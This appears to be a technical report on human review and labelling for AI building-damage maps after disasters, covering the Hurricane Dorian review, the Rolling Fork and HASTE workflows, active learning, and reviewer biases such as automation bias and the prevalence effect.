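The combined figure also mixes two kinds of reference data. For the dialysis centres, the researchers had reports from the ground, and Microsoft's map detected none of the four damaged centres while Google's detected one. For the hospitals, two members of the team judged the damage from satellite images, and Microsoft's map detected all three damaged hospitals while Google's detected two. The maps did much better when the reference data also came from satellite images, though the numbers are tiny and the buildings differ in size.

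Most published results for recent deployments use this easier kind of reference. *HASTE* reports a recall of 96% and a precision of 82% for Black River, Jamaica, after Hurricane Melissa, but analysts had labelled the validation sample by looking at the images. *HASTE* acknowledges that such figures measure agreement with an expert's reading of the images.

When a damage map disagrees with a ground survey, the problem may be in the survey. After the 2021 earthquake in Haiti, damage rates from satellite images differed starkly from those found through street-level photographs and door-to-door visits. *A Bayesian Approach for Earthquake Impact Modelling* (2024) suggests that the satellite images may have missed damage or that the surveyors may have chosen an unrepresentative set of buildings.

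### What a second look at the same image can't correct

Suppose an earthquake crushes the open ground floor of a three-storey apartment block, and the two upper floors drop about three metres but stay upright with the roof intact. From directly above, the building looks the same as before, so the classifier grades it "no damage". A careful reviewer of the image agrees, but an inspector in the street would see at once that the ground floor had collapsed.

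Satellites look almost straight down, so damage to the sides and foundations of buildings is easy to miss. *Multiclass Post-Earthquake Building Assessment Integrating High-Resolution Optical and SAR Satellite Imagery* (2024) describes how the overhead view also makes the middle grades of earthquake damage hard to tell apart. In the 2010 Haiti comparison, analysts could not classify the higher damage levels from satellite images because they could not see these parts of the buildings.

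Damage that the image doesn't show limits how much review can improve recall. Suppose an earthquake badly damages 100 buildings, 30 of which look intact from above. If the classifier finds 50 of the 70 with visible damage, its recall is 50%. A perfect reviewer would find the other 20 and raise recall to 70%, but more reviewers looking at the same image could not raise it further. If the evaluators had also taken their labels from the image, they would have measured the reviewed map's recall as 100%.

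The Haiyan study included a small test of such a review. The researchers rechecked the satellite images of 25 buildings that volunteers had marked as undamaged but surveyors had found badly damaged or destroyed. Most of these buildings looked undamaged in the images, or the images were too unclear to judge. The report attributes only 20% of the reviewed tags to volunteer error rather than the limits of the images, so a second reader could have corrected about one in five. In the mailing-list thread *Interim Report* (2014), one member objected that the study's early summary and conclusion had left out this limitation of the images.

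Reviewers can still correct errors when the evidence is in the image. In the Turkey study, Ramachandran and colleagues found 11 facilities where at least one map had misjudged the damage. Six of these appeared completely destroyed, with substantial rubble, but one or both maps had failed to flag them. Anyone checking the image could have corrected those six grades. According to *HASTE*, one reason Microsoft's map misses such damage is that its method doesn't count rubble outside a building's outline.

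To find hidden damage, a reviewer needs other evidence, such as a street-level photograph, an angled drone image or a report from someone at the building. The condition of nearby buildings can also help. When Ramachandran and colleagues flagged every facility in the most heavily damaged areas, rather than relying on each building's own grade, they found five of the seven damaged facilities with Microsoft's map, up from three, and four with Google's. False alarms rose from two to four with Microsoft's map and from one to five with Google's.

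## Using people's labels to train a model for the current disaster

A reviewer who sees a flooded house graded "none" and changes the grade corrects one photograph. If engineers also train the model on that photograph and others like it, the grades of all later flood photographs can change. Imran and colleagues call correcting the output "verification" and guiding the model "supervision".

During Hurricane Dorian, the experts rejected the severity grades of 7,163 images. Their corrections had no effect on the 48,444 graded images that no expert examined. Training the model on corrections can improve the grades of unexamined images, but a wrong correction may then affect many grades instead of one.

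### Retraining on the Dorian labels

After the storm, Imran and colleagues split the 28,050 images with expert answers into 19,635 for training, 2,861 for development and 5,554 for testing. They trained four versions of the damage classifier and scored them all on the test images. Two versions used data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, typically flipped, cropped or brightened.

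| Training data | Augmentation | Macro precision | Macro recall | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier disasters | No | 0.526 | 0.684 | 0.570 |
| Earlier disasters | Yes | 0.510 | 0.650 | 0.547 |
| Earlier disasters and Dorian | No | 0.669 | 0.691 | 0.678 |
| Earlier disasters and Dorian | Yes | 0.716 | 0.721 | 0.718 |

Training on the experts' labels raised macro F1 by 0.108 without augmentation and by 0.171 with it. Precision improved far more than recall, so the main benefit was probably fewer false alarms. The new training images were well suited to reducing these because 17,675 of them (90%) showed no damage, which gave the model many examples of the harmless pictures people post during a hurricane.

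The test images came from the same storm and the same 42 hours of reviewing as the new training images, so the experiment shows how much labels from a disaster help classify other images of that disaster. Imran and colleagues hoped the retrained model would be better in future disasters but did not test it on one.

Retraining during the storm would have required earlier labels. The review ended on 8 September, and only 9,063 of the 77,580 relevant images (12%) arrived after that. Even a model retrained that night could have graded only those images as they came in, although the team could also have used it to regrade the older ones.

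### The Rolling Fork workflow

Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab made labelling the first step of the response when a tornado struck Rolling Fork, Mississippi, on 24 March 2023. Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid building damage assessment workflow*, describe how the lab worked with the American Red Cross. A satellite took a clear picture of the town the next day, and on 26 March the team delivered damage estimates for 1,347 buildings. The workflow has six steps:

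1. The team obtains a satellite image taken after the disaster and building footprints for the same area.
2. Someone labels a random selection of buildings as damaged or not damaged. The team sets these labels aside for checking the model.
3. Someone draws outlines around examples to train on. At Rolling Fork there were 153: 34 of background, 71 of undamaged buildings and 48 of damaged buildings.
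4. Engineers fine-tune a U-Net that started from everyday photographs, and the model assigns every pixel in the scene to one of those three classes.
5. Software calculates the percentage of each footprint that the model classified as damaged.
6. The team compares the results with the labels from step 2 and repeats the process until they are good enough.

The whole process took less than two hours per scene. It needed no image from before the tornado and no damage labels from earlier disasters. The model only had to work on one image of one town, so it did not need to generalize.

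Red Cross workers later assessed 909 addresses on the ground, and the researchers matched 830 of them to a building footprint within 20 metres. They counted a building as flagged if the model marked any part of it as damaged. Precision was 0.86 and recall 0.80 when "damaged" meant major damage or destroyed. When it meant only destroyed, precision was 0.84 and recall 0.90.

These figures suggest that the model missed most of the buildings with major damage. Of every 100 buildings it flagged, about 84 were destroyed and 2 had major damage. The recall figures imply that for every 100 flags there were about 93 destroyed buildings and 14 with major damage in total, so recall for major damage alone was only about 15%. The workflow was good at finding destroyed houses, but a crew looking for badly damaged houses that were still standing would have needed another source.

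Precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.74 against 250 labels based on the satellite image. Under the workflow, the team keeps adjusting the model until it does well on such labels, which can make the final score too high.

### How HASTE works

HASTE, which Microsoft's lab described in July 2026, turns this workflow into a website that analysts can use without writing code. The lab has used HASTE and its predecessors in 31 disasters, including the 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela. Analysts can choose between two methods, both of which need only an image from after the disaster and attach their results to building footprints.

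For segmentation, the analyst draws polygons around examples of background, intact buildings and damaged buildings. HASTE trains a new U-Net on the labelled pixels and ignores the rest. HASTE also labels a strip a few metres wide around each building as background, so that the model learns where buildings end.

The analyst can also sweep a coarse outline around a large area that is clearly undamaged. HASTE then adds a penalty for any damage the model predicts there. During training, the program tries to reduce this total:

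loss = average of −ln(p(correct class)) over labelled pixels + average of p(damaged) over pixels in the undamaged area

A labelled pixel adds 0.22 to the sum in the first average if the model assigns the correct class a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if that probability is 0.1. A pixel in the undamaged area with a 0.3 probability of damage adds 0.3 to the second sum. The analyst can therefore discourage false alarms across a neighbourhood without outlining every house.

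After training, HASTE calculates the damaged share of each building footprint, then repeats this with the outline widened by 10 and 20 metres. The wider outlines allow for misplaced footprints and nearby rubble, but on a dense street they would also include neighbouring buildings.

**Footprint embedding.** A pretrained network first converts each building's part of the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The analyst clicks on a few buildings and labels them, and a logistic regression in the web browser learns to separate the damaged ones from the intact ones. It multiplies each number *x* by a weight *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

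p(damaged) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training adjusts only the classifier's weights and constant, while the large network stays fixed. A penalty on large weights makes the classifier less likely to rely too heavily on a feature that a few examples share by chance. Training can start with three labelled buildings if they cover at least two classes. After each new label, the browser updates the scores of the buildings in view.

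| | Segmentation | Footprint embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's task | Draw polygons | Click on buildings |
| What HASTE trains | A new U-Net for each scene | A logistic regression |
| Time for each round | One to two hours | Seconds, once the embeddings are ready |
| Result | A class for every pixel and a damaged share for each footprint | A score for each footprint |
| Damage outside known footprints | Appears on the pixel map | Missed |

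### How well HASTE works

The lab tested the embedding method on xBD by training a separate classifier for each disaster and scoring it on scenes left out of training. The score is AUC, which here measures how often the classifier ranks a damaged building above an intact one.

| Model | 1% of training labels | 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 embeddings, pretrained on satellite images | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
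| MOSAIKS embeddings | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | – |
| Fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 network | 0.77 | – | – | – | 0.88 |

With 5% of the labels, the best embeddings did as well as the fine-tuned network did with all of them. But the comparison favoured the embeddings because each disaster had its own classifier, while a single ResNet-50 covered them all. The platform also defaults to MOSAIKS, the weakest option tested, and summarises each building in less detail than the experiments did, so its default settings are unlikely to match the scores in the top row.

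*HASTE* calls these experiments preliminary and notes that xBD's images and footprints line up better than those in most real responses. The lab has not run a matching test of the segmentation method, which it used in Jamaica, Madagascar and Venezuela. The evidence for that method comes from individual deployments:

| Scene | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Lahaina wildfire, 2023 | 99% | 96% |
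| Montego Bay after Hurricane Melissa, 2025 | 86% | 71% |
| St. Elizabeth after Hurricane Melissa, 2025 | 76% | 91% |
| Toamasina after Cyclone Gezani, February 2026 | 97% | 79% |
| Toamasina, March 2026 | 83% | 87% |

At Lahaina, the lab delivered its map four hours after the image became available. The results for Jamaica and Madagascar measure agreement with people who read the images.

HASTE also uses the checked sample to estimate the total number of damaged buildings. For Montego Bay, it estimated 18,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 15,000 to 20,000. The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the sample's limited size.

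The February map of Toamasina marks many buildings as damaged that the March map marks as undamaged. Owners may have repaired some of them, but the two models may also have classified unchanged buildings differently, and the lab could not separate these causes. The lab describes the maps as aids for setting priorities that do not replace field checks.

Better pretraining may reduce the number of labels needed. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (2026) tests SIREN, a model whose main network learned from scenes without damage labels. When trained on 600 damage-labelled scenes, SIREN miscounted damaged buildings by an average of 3.5 per scene, slightly less than a comparison model trained on 1,600. More labels still reduced SIREN's error, from 6.1 with 100 scenes to 2.9 with 4,627.

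### Choosing which images to label

In HASTE, the analyst decides which buildings to label. The lab plans to add active learning, in which a program suggests the images whose labels are likely to improve the model most.

The simplest version picks images for which the current model's predictions are uncertain. *Active Learning for Event Detection in Support of Disaster Analysis Applications* (Said, Ahmad and colleagues, 2019) compares three measures of uncertainty. Least confidence is 1 minus the highest class probability. Margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, so a smaller margin means more uncertainty. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, uses all the probabilities.

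| Photograph | None | Mild | Severe | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 1.27 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.54 |
| F | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Margin would send D to a person, while the other two measures would send E. None would send F. Another method, query by committee, runs several models and picks the images they disagree on.

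Said and colleagues started with 160 labelled social media images, 20 for each of eight types of disaster, and added one image at a time. Accuracy was initially between 39% and 53%, reached about 70% after 1,000 additions, and barely changed over the next 1,000. The task was to name the type of disaster, which is easier than grading damage. They did not compare their methods of choosing images with adding images at random, so the experiment can't show how much those methods helped.

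Choosing images the model is uncertain about can distort a team's estimate of how much of the area is damaged. Bai, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Disaster Response via Cost-effective Unbiased Class Rate Estimation*, tested this on a collection of everyday images in which 10% belonged to the target class. In the early rounds, the images chosen for uncertainty gave an estimate of 27% to 38%. A team that estimated damage this way could report three times the true rate.

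Their alternative is to divide the images into groups by model score and sample every group at random, taking more from the groups where the labels vary most. Under this method, called Neyman allocation, each group's share of the labels is proportional to its size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where *p* is the share of positive images in the group.

Suppose a team could afford 1,000 labels for the Dorian images and already had a rough idea of the damage rate in each grade:

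| System's grade | Images | Damage rate | Simple random sample | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 11,044 | 53.3% | 142 | 260 |
| Mild | 15,342 | 19.5% | 198 | 290 |
| None | 51,194 | 3.6% | 660 | 450 |

To estimate the overall rate, the team would weight each group's result by the group's size. The variance of the estimate would be about 38% lower than with a simple random sample of the same size, so roughly 620 labels would give the same precision as 1,000 randomly sampled ones. The same labels could also train the model. On xBD images from Hurricanes Harvey and Matthew, Bai and colleagues found that this sampling method trained a better damage classifier than random sampling, and a slightly better one than choosing images the model was uncertain about.

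Active learning also has a cold-start problem, because a model trained on very few labels is poor at identifying which images are difficult for it. In Bai and colleagues' tests, a network that began with 100 labels did much worse than one that began with 1,000. HASTE's developers suggest labeling a varied set of buildings first and the ones the model is uncertain about later. In their early experiments, spreading the first labels across different kinds of buildings worked better than choosing buildings at random.

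### Correcting where a network looks

A label such as "severe" doesn't identify which part of a photograph shows the damage. A network may reach the right answer from the wrong part of the picture, and then fail when that part changes. *Crowd-Assisted Disaster Scene Assessment with Human-AI Interactive Attention* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes iDSA, a system in which paid online workers mark the damage as well as grade it.

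A committee of networks grades the new images. The system selects those with the highest entropy and replaces any that look too similar to one another. Three workers then score the damage in each selected image from 0 to 5 and outline the area they based the score on. A total above 10 means severe damage, and a total of 0 or 1 means none. A pixel counts as part of the damaged area if at least two workers included it.

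The system also produces a heat map for each network, showing which parts of the image contributed most to that network's output. It compares this map with the workers' drawing using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If the workers mark 1,000 pixels, the network's map covers 1,200, and 700 pixels are in both, the IoU is 700 / 1,500, or 0.47.

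Networks whose maps match the drawings better get more weight in a combined map. The system uses the combined map to remove irrelevant parts of each image before a final network detects damage. The workers' drawings therefore affect how the system processes images that no worker has seen. iDSA then grades severity by measuring how much of the picture shows damage and adjusting for how close the camera was, using objects of known size such as cars.

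Zhang and colleagues trained the system on 19,104 images from the 2015 Nepal earthquake and tested it on 2,280 from the 2016 Ecuador earthquake, some of which workers also labelled.

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| iDSA | 0.867 |
| iDSA without the attention network | 0.824 |
| iDSA without the camera-distance adjustment | 0.816 |
| Ordinary active learning | 0.818 |
| Best single network | 0.809 |

Correcting the networks' attention helped, but adjusting for camera distance, which needs no human input, helped slightly more. With workers labelling a quarter of the images, iDSA's maps had an average IoU of 0.598, compared with 0.499 for ordinary active learning. The total delay in each round was just over eight minutes, including about seven spent waiting for the workers. That is fast enough for a damage map. However, the test covered only one new disaster, which was of the same type as the training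 disaster.

### Labels from one district used in another

An analyst may have time to label only one town in a large disaster area. In *Smart Transfer*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model trained on labels from eight places classifies building damage in a ninth, using satellite images of towns and cities hit by the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. Their best method groups the typical appearances of damaged and intact buildings and trains the model to keep the two sets apart.

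The model trained without local labels had an average F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.62 for a standard model trained with labels from all nine places. The difference varied widely between places. In Kahramanmaraş, F1 fell from 0.74 with local labels to 0.67 without them, but in Sakçagözü it rose from 0.60 to 0.68. Part of that rise may come from the better training method, which the standard model did not use.

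Labels from other disasters carry over much less well than labels between these places, which shared an earthquake and a type of satellite image. *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* reports that a model trained on 14 past disasters had an F1 of 30% to 41% on a tornado, a volcanic eruption and a wildfire. Adapting the model with 400 labelled damaged buildings from each new disaster raised F1 to between 83% and 92%. The method needs no labelled intact buildings, because it infers likely ones from the unlabelled buildings.

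Adapting a model without any new labels is less reliable. One such method, TPDS, scored 76% on the eruption but only 24% on the wildfire, where the unadapted model scored 41%. In a 2026 competition, the winning team adapted its model by training it on the model's own most confident predictions for the new images. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026), the report on the competition, credits this and other changes with raising the score from 0.11 to 0.18, but warns that a model trained this way can reinforce its own errors. A few human labels in each new district would help detect this.

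### Hasty and mistaken labels

Each mistake matters more when a model learns from very few labels. Five wrong labels among Rolling Fork's 48 damaged examples would make up about 10% of that class. If an analyst using HASTE's embedding method has clicked on only three buildings, one wrong click is a third of the training data.

Failing to label damage may be the most harmful labelling mistake. *Distribution-aware Noisy-label Crack Segmentation* (2024) cites an experiment in which researchers simulated different labelling errors in images of cracks, and leaving cracks unmarked hurt the model most. The result may not hold for buildings, but it suggests care with HASTE's sweep tool. An analyst who sweeps a street without noticing two damaged houses trains the model to ignore signs of damage.

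Asking several people to label the same image can reduce errors. In *Disaster mapping from satellites* (2021), Kuzin, Simmons and colleagues had volunteers mark damage with single points, which is faster than drawing outlines. The volunteers placed the points inconsistently, so the researchers combined them before training a damage detector.

The rule for combining labellers' answers also affects the model. *Damage Estimation and Localization from Sparse Aerial Imagery* (2021) used images that usually had three to five labellers each. It trained one model on labels that at least two labellers had chosen, another on labels that at least three had chosen, and a third on labels selected by a rule that also considered the share of labellers who agreed. Each model was most accurate when tested against labels selected by its own rule.

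If the same analyst labels both the training images and the validation sample, and always mistakes blue tarpaulins for intact roofs, the model can score well by repeating the mistake. A second person should label the validation sample without seeing the model's predictions.

### Too few damaged examples

If 1% of buildings are damaged, a random sample of 100 will include one damaged building on average and has a 37% chance of including none. Finding 50 damaged ones would require looking at about 5,000 buildings.

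An existing classifier can shorten the search for damaged images, even if its grades are too unreliable to publish. At the rates seen during Dorian, an analyst would need to check about 94 images graded severe to find 50 damaged ones, rather than about 500 random images. But this search mostly finds damage the old model already recognises. The Dorian classifier often missed floods, so examples found this way would include too few of them. According to *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability*, a model may fail to recognise kinds of damage absent from its labelled examples.

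Keeping the old training images can help when people have labeled few images from the current disaster. The Hurricane Dorian review supplied only 1,016 images of severe damage for training, while the earlier collection had 11,510, and the retrained models used both. Old images are less useful if the new disaster causes damage that looks different.

The model is also hard to check when damage is rare. If a validation sample contains ten damaged buildings and the model finds eight, its measured recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. The team can't tell whether the model misses half of the damage or almost none, so it needs more examples of damaged buildings before it relies on the map.

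## How much reviewers can check and how they err

Human checks and event-specific labels help only if people can produce them in time and get most of them right. During Hurricane Dorian, 28 volunteers judged 29,136 images in 42 hours, or about 694 an hour as a group. The table uses that pace to estimate how many hours other groups of images from the storm would take.

| Images to review | Number | Hours at the Dorian pace |
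|---|---|---|
| All downloaded images | 279,819 | 403 |
| Relevant images | 77,580 | 112 |
| Images graded as damaged | 26,386 | 38 |

Removing duplicates and junk would save the team about 290 hours. Skipping the images graded "none" would save another 74 hours, but the team would then miss an estimated 1,820 images in that group that do show damage.

The pace probably reflects how many volunteers were available rather than how fast they could judge an image. If all 28 had worked the whole time, each would have judged one image every 2.4 minutes. At ten seconds an image, the job would take 81 hours of work, or about three hours per volunteer.

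A team of this size could probably have checked every relevant image. Relevant images peaked at 10,018 on 5 September, about 14 hours of work at the Dorian pace. The average over the whole collection was seven hours a day. But the review began on the evening of 6 September, when at least two thirds of the relevant images had already arrived. The late start limited what the volunteers could cover at least as much as their speed did.

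### Where drone teams lost time

Review was not the main delay in the 2024 drone deployments, although drone teams at recent disasters have delivered 47 to 369 gigabytes of images a day. Manzini and colleagues report that their model graded 415 buildings after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in about 18 minutes, or 2.6 seconds per building. The paper doesn't give the time the researchers then took to inspect every grade, but it can be estimated from *Looks Can be Deceiving*, in which annotators spent a median of two seconds on each building outline in drone images. Image tile edges had split many buildings, so there were about two outlines per building on average. At that pace, looking once at all 415 buildings would take about half an hour, or about five hours for a reviewer who worked ten times as slowly.

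Moving the images took much longer. The researchers received images about a day after the field team reported collecting them. Connections in the field were weak, and other operational work had priority on them. In Pennsylvania, the researchers had to download 456 gigabytes through a web browser.

Aligning building footprints was also manual. Dekle Beach needed 13 adjustments for 46 footprints, and at that rate 415 buildings would need about 117 adjustments. During Debby, the emergency operations centre had one mapping specialist, who soon had too much work. In response, the researchers added spreadsheets and PDF files with street addresses, which staff could read without mapping software.

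Review would become the bottleneck in a larger disaster. The satellite scene of Montego Bay after Hurricane Melissa showed about 44,000 buildings free of cloud. At ten seconds each, one reviewer would need 122 hours to check them. Manzini and colleagues already consider their arrangement unsustainable, because it relies on researchers who may not be available for the next storm.

### The UN and Google speed test

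Analysts at the UN Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) compare satellite images from before and after a disaster by eye, and they often struggle to meet demand. Bromley, Jauer and Matias, who work for UNOSAT, the UN Secretariat and Google, describe a system meant to speed this up. In tests on nine emergencies between 2021 and 2024, the system let the team cover seven times the area on average and produce "directional findings" in one sixth of the time, or under a day.

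People still do much of the work:

1. Analysts obtain images from before and after the disaster and lay building footprints over them.
2. A general model called SKAI Zero-Shot makes a heat map of likely damage, and the analysts use it to choose areas for closer study.
3. Software selects a sample of buildings from different groups, and the analysts label the damage to each.
4. Engineers fine-tune a second SKAI model on those labels, and it grades the remaining buildings.
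5. An analyst reviews the grades and corrects them where necessary before UNOSAT publishes the map.

To measure the gains, the team compared assisted assessments with fully manual ones of the same nine emergencies, which they had chosen partly because data were available. These included earthquakes, floods, storms, a fire and a volcanic eruption. Multiplying the two averages to get a 42-fold gain may not be valid, because Bromley and colleagues don't state whether the shorter time applies to the larger area.

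The time saving applies to directional findings, which give an early indication of where the damage is, and may not apply to the corrected map. Obtaining the images can take from less than a day to several days, and a faster model can't shorten that wait.

The final review could still take substantial work. The fine-tuned model needed a large, balanced training sample, with at least 500 examples of each class, to reach an accuracy of 0.75 or more. At an accuracy of 0.75, a map of 10,000 buildings would contain 2,500 wrong grades, which the analyst would have to find before correcting them. The test shows that the system gives analysts a first picture much faster, but not that they can produce a checked map six times as fast.

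### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how people using automated systems act on incorrect advice and overlook problems the system does not flag. A damage reviewer might approve a "severe" grade for a pile of rubbish, or leave a flooded house graded "none".

The clearest numbers come from breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

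| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings otherwise | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these cases right. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, close to the 26% of severity grades that the Dorian volunteers rejected. However, the experimenters invented the suggestions, so radiologists may treat those from a real product differently.

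Other medical evidence suggests a smaller effect. A reviewer who agrees with a wrong answer might have made the same mistake alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested this with eight pathologists, who read the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Their diagnoses matched a wrong AI answer 93 times. In 81 of those cases, the pathologist was also wrong without the AI, so only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong.

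Motivation and familiarity with the task may explain some of the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work. This is mildly reassuring about the Dorian volunteers, who were trained and had searched for damage pictures in earlier disasters.

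The effort of making a correction also affects how reviewers err. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company emissions tables. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group made fewer corrections, so they accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. In damage assessment this could still be harmful, because missing a collapsed house is usually worse than checking an intact one.

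Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules. Reviewers face a similar problem with a building on the border between minor and major damage, because they have to know the definitions as well as look at the picture. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors. Offering the most accurate tenth of participants a £0.75 bonus made no clear difference, though a larger bonus might have.

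The people who receive damage maps may not look for errors either. When Manzini and colleagues trained 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies to use their system, the practitioners asked only one question about how the researchers had evaluated the model. They were more interested in whether its output would fit their existing work.

### Leaving an earlier answer unchanged

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first answer one sees or reaches. Unlike automation bias, it doesn't require a machine, since a reviewer can also anchor on a colleague's label or their own first impression.

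*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured how much seeing an AI's answer influences people on general tasks. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, participants adopted 77% of its correct suggestions and 61% of its wrong ones. The narrow gap suggests they often could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. These results are relevant to damage classification systems that send people their least certain images and show the AI's grade beside each image.

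The best evidence on disaster images concerns people checking other people's labels. In the labelling project that *Looks Can be Deceiving* analyses, the final committee agreed with 83% of reviewers' label changes for images from crewed aircraft and 77% for satellite images. Most of the committee's revisions were to labels that reviewers had left unchanged. It revised 13.5% of those labels for crewed-aircraft images and 20.3% for satellite images.

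Anchoring could explain why reviewers left so many labels unchanged, but so could haste or images that were hard to classify. The committee also saw the existing labels, so anchoring may have led it to leave some mistakes in place too. Most of the committee's changes to damage grades were increases (59% for drone images, 75% for crewed aircraft and 63% for satellites). A single review therefore tended to leave damage graded too low, at least by the committee's standard.

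### Missing rare damage

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. If nearly every picture shows an intact house, reviewers get used to answering "no damage". Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Experts found damage in about 10% of the Dorian images they judged, but trained volunteers probably recognise damage in a photograph more easily than students recognise a cancerous cell.

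Majority voting can make this error worse. If each of three reviewers independently finds a share *p* of the damaged images, the share that at least two of them find is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Three reviewers who each find 80% of the damage would find 90% by majority vote. If each finds 48.9%, as in the blood-cell experiment, they would find 48.4% by majority vote. Epping and colleagues saw the same pattern with votes of up to seven people, where larger groups missed more at 10% prevalence.

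The effect of scarcity on missed targets is less clear for aerial images. In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman, 2024), 24 students looked for small solar panels in aerial photographs of the Negev desert. The photographs covered two areas with the same number of panels, one 27 times as large as the other. The share of panels the students missed did not differ significantly between the two areas. Precision was 0.04 lower in the larger area, so scarcity led to more false detections instead. In both areas, the students missed real panels more often than they marked false ones. Six of the students had professional experience, averaging 22 months, and did no better than the rest.

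Sorting images by machine grade changes how common damage is in each reviewer's queue. In the Dorian images, damage was about 15 times as common among those graded severe as among those graded none. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* raises the possibility that radiologists unconsciously shift their threshold when AI sorts cases by expected cancer prevalence. If damage reviewers do the same, someone who reviews only the "none" group may miss the most damage, even though that group contains the damage the classifier missed.

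Reviewers can't always tell when software has missed something. *AegisBench* (2026) tested software that detects people in drone footage for search and rescue. In poor conditions, the software mostly failed to detect people at all rather than marking them in the wrong place. An operator watching a night flight with no detections can't tell whether the area is empty or the software isn't working. Similarly, on a damage map that highlights only flagged buildings, a reviewer can't tell whether an unmarked building is undamaged or was missed.

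### Fatigue and disagreement

Fatigue is a loss of attention or accuracy as someone keeps working. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewing labels can be almost as tedious as making them and that people avoid the effort when they can. This is practical advice rather than an experimental finding. Neither the Dorian papers nor *Looks Can be Deceiving* reports whether reviewers became less accurate during a shift, so there is no good basis for setting a maximum shift length.

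A team could measure fatigue by giving reviewers images with known answers at the start and end of a shift. Even with 100 test images in each period, a drop in accuracy from 90% to 80% would be barely distinguishable from chance variation.

Reviewers also disagree, partly because they make mistakes and partly because the grades are vague. In the project behind *Looks Can be Deceiving*, the committee changed 25.3% of the original labels on images from crewed aircraft and 37.0% of those on satellite images. A single review removed about 44% of this disagreement for each kind of image. The committee's answer was the project's final label, not an inspector's finding, so the remaining disagreement is not an error rate.

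The original annotators did not slow down for the harder satellite images. Their median time per building outline was 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.0 for drone images, although the committee changed far more of the satellite labels. The labelling software recorded only whole seconds for each tile, so the small difference may mean little. But a fixed time per building would be a poor way to plan a review that uses several kinds of image.

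### The Dorian review page

The page that Imran and colleagues built for Dorian combined several of these risks. It showed each photograph with the system's grade highlighted and asked the reviewer to choose between "damage", "no damage" and "don't know or can't judge". Reviewers who chose "damage" then had to make a second choice, the severity. If reviewers avoid extra work, as in Beck and colleagues' experiment, this layout would have made them slightly more likely to choose "no damage".

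Each volunteer was told to go through a tutorial with examples of every grade before starting, and the page had a box for comments.

The main uncertainty is how often the volunteer approved a wrong "none". If they overlooked 10% of the damaged images with that grade, the system's recall on the judged images would be 73% instead of 75%. If they accepted wrong answers as often as participants did on the general tasks, 61% of the time, recall would be only 53%. The second case is probably too pessimistic, because those questions were chosen for being hard. But the published counts can't rule it out, because they don't separate damaged images the volunteer wrongly approved from images that show no damage.

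The team lead rechecked about 2,000 judgments, or 7%. Imran and colleagues describe the recheck only as quality assurance and do not report how the lead chose the images. If the lead had chosen them at random, graded them without seeing either earlier answer and counted the differences, the team could have estimated the rate of disagreement to within about two percentage points.

### Remedies and what they cost

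The table estimates how much extra work several remedies would have added to the 42-hour Dorian review, at 694 images an hour.

| Remedy | Extra images to view | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|
| Blind first judgement, then a second look at disagreements | 7,163 | 10 |
| Second reviewer for a random tenth | 2,914 | 4 |
| Second reviewer for every image | 29,136 | 42 |
| Two more reviewers for every image | 58,272 | 84 |
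| Planted test images, one in ten | 3,237 | 5 |
| Planted test images, one in three | 14,568 | 21 |

In a blind first judgement, the reviewer grades the image before seeing the system's answer, so the system can't influence that grade. Software then compares the two and sends disagreements for a second look. The estimate of ten hours assumes that blind reviewers would disagree with the system as often as the Dorian volunteers did. Blind reviewers would probably disagree more often, and judging from scratch may also take longer than approving a suggestion.

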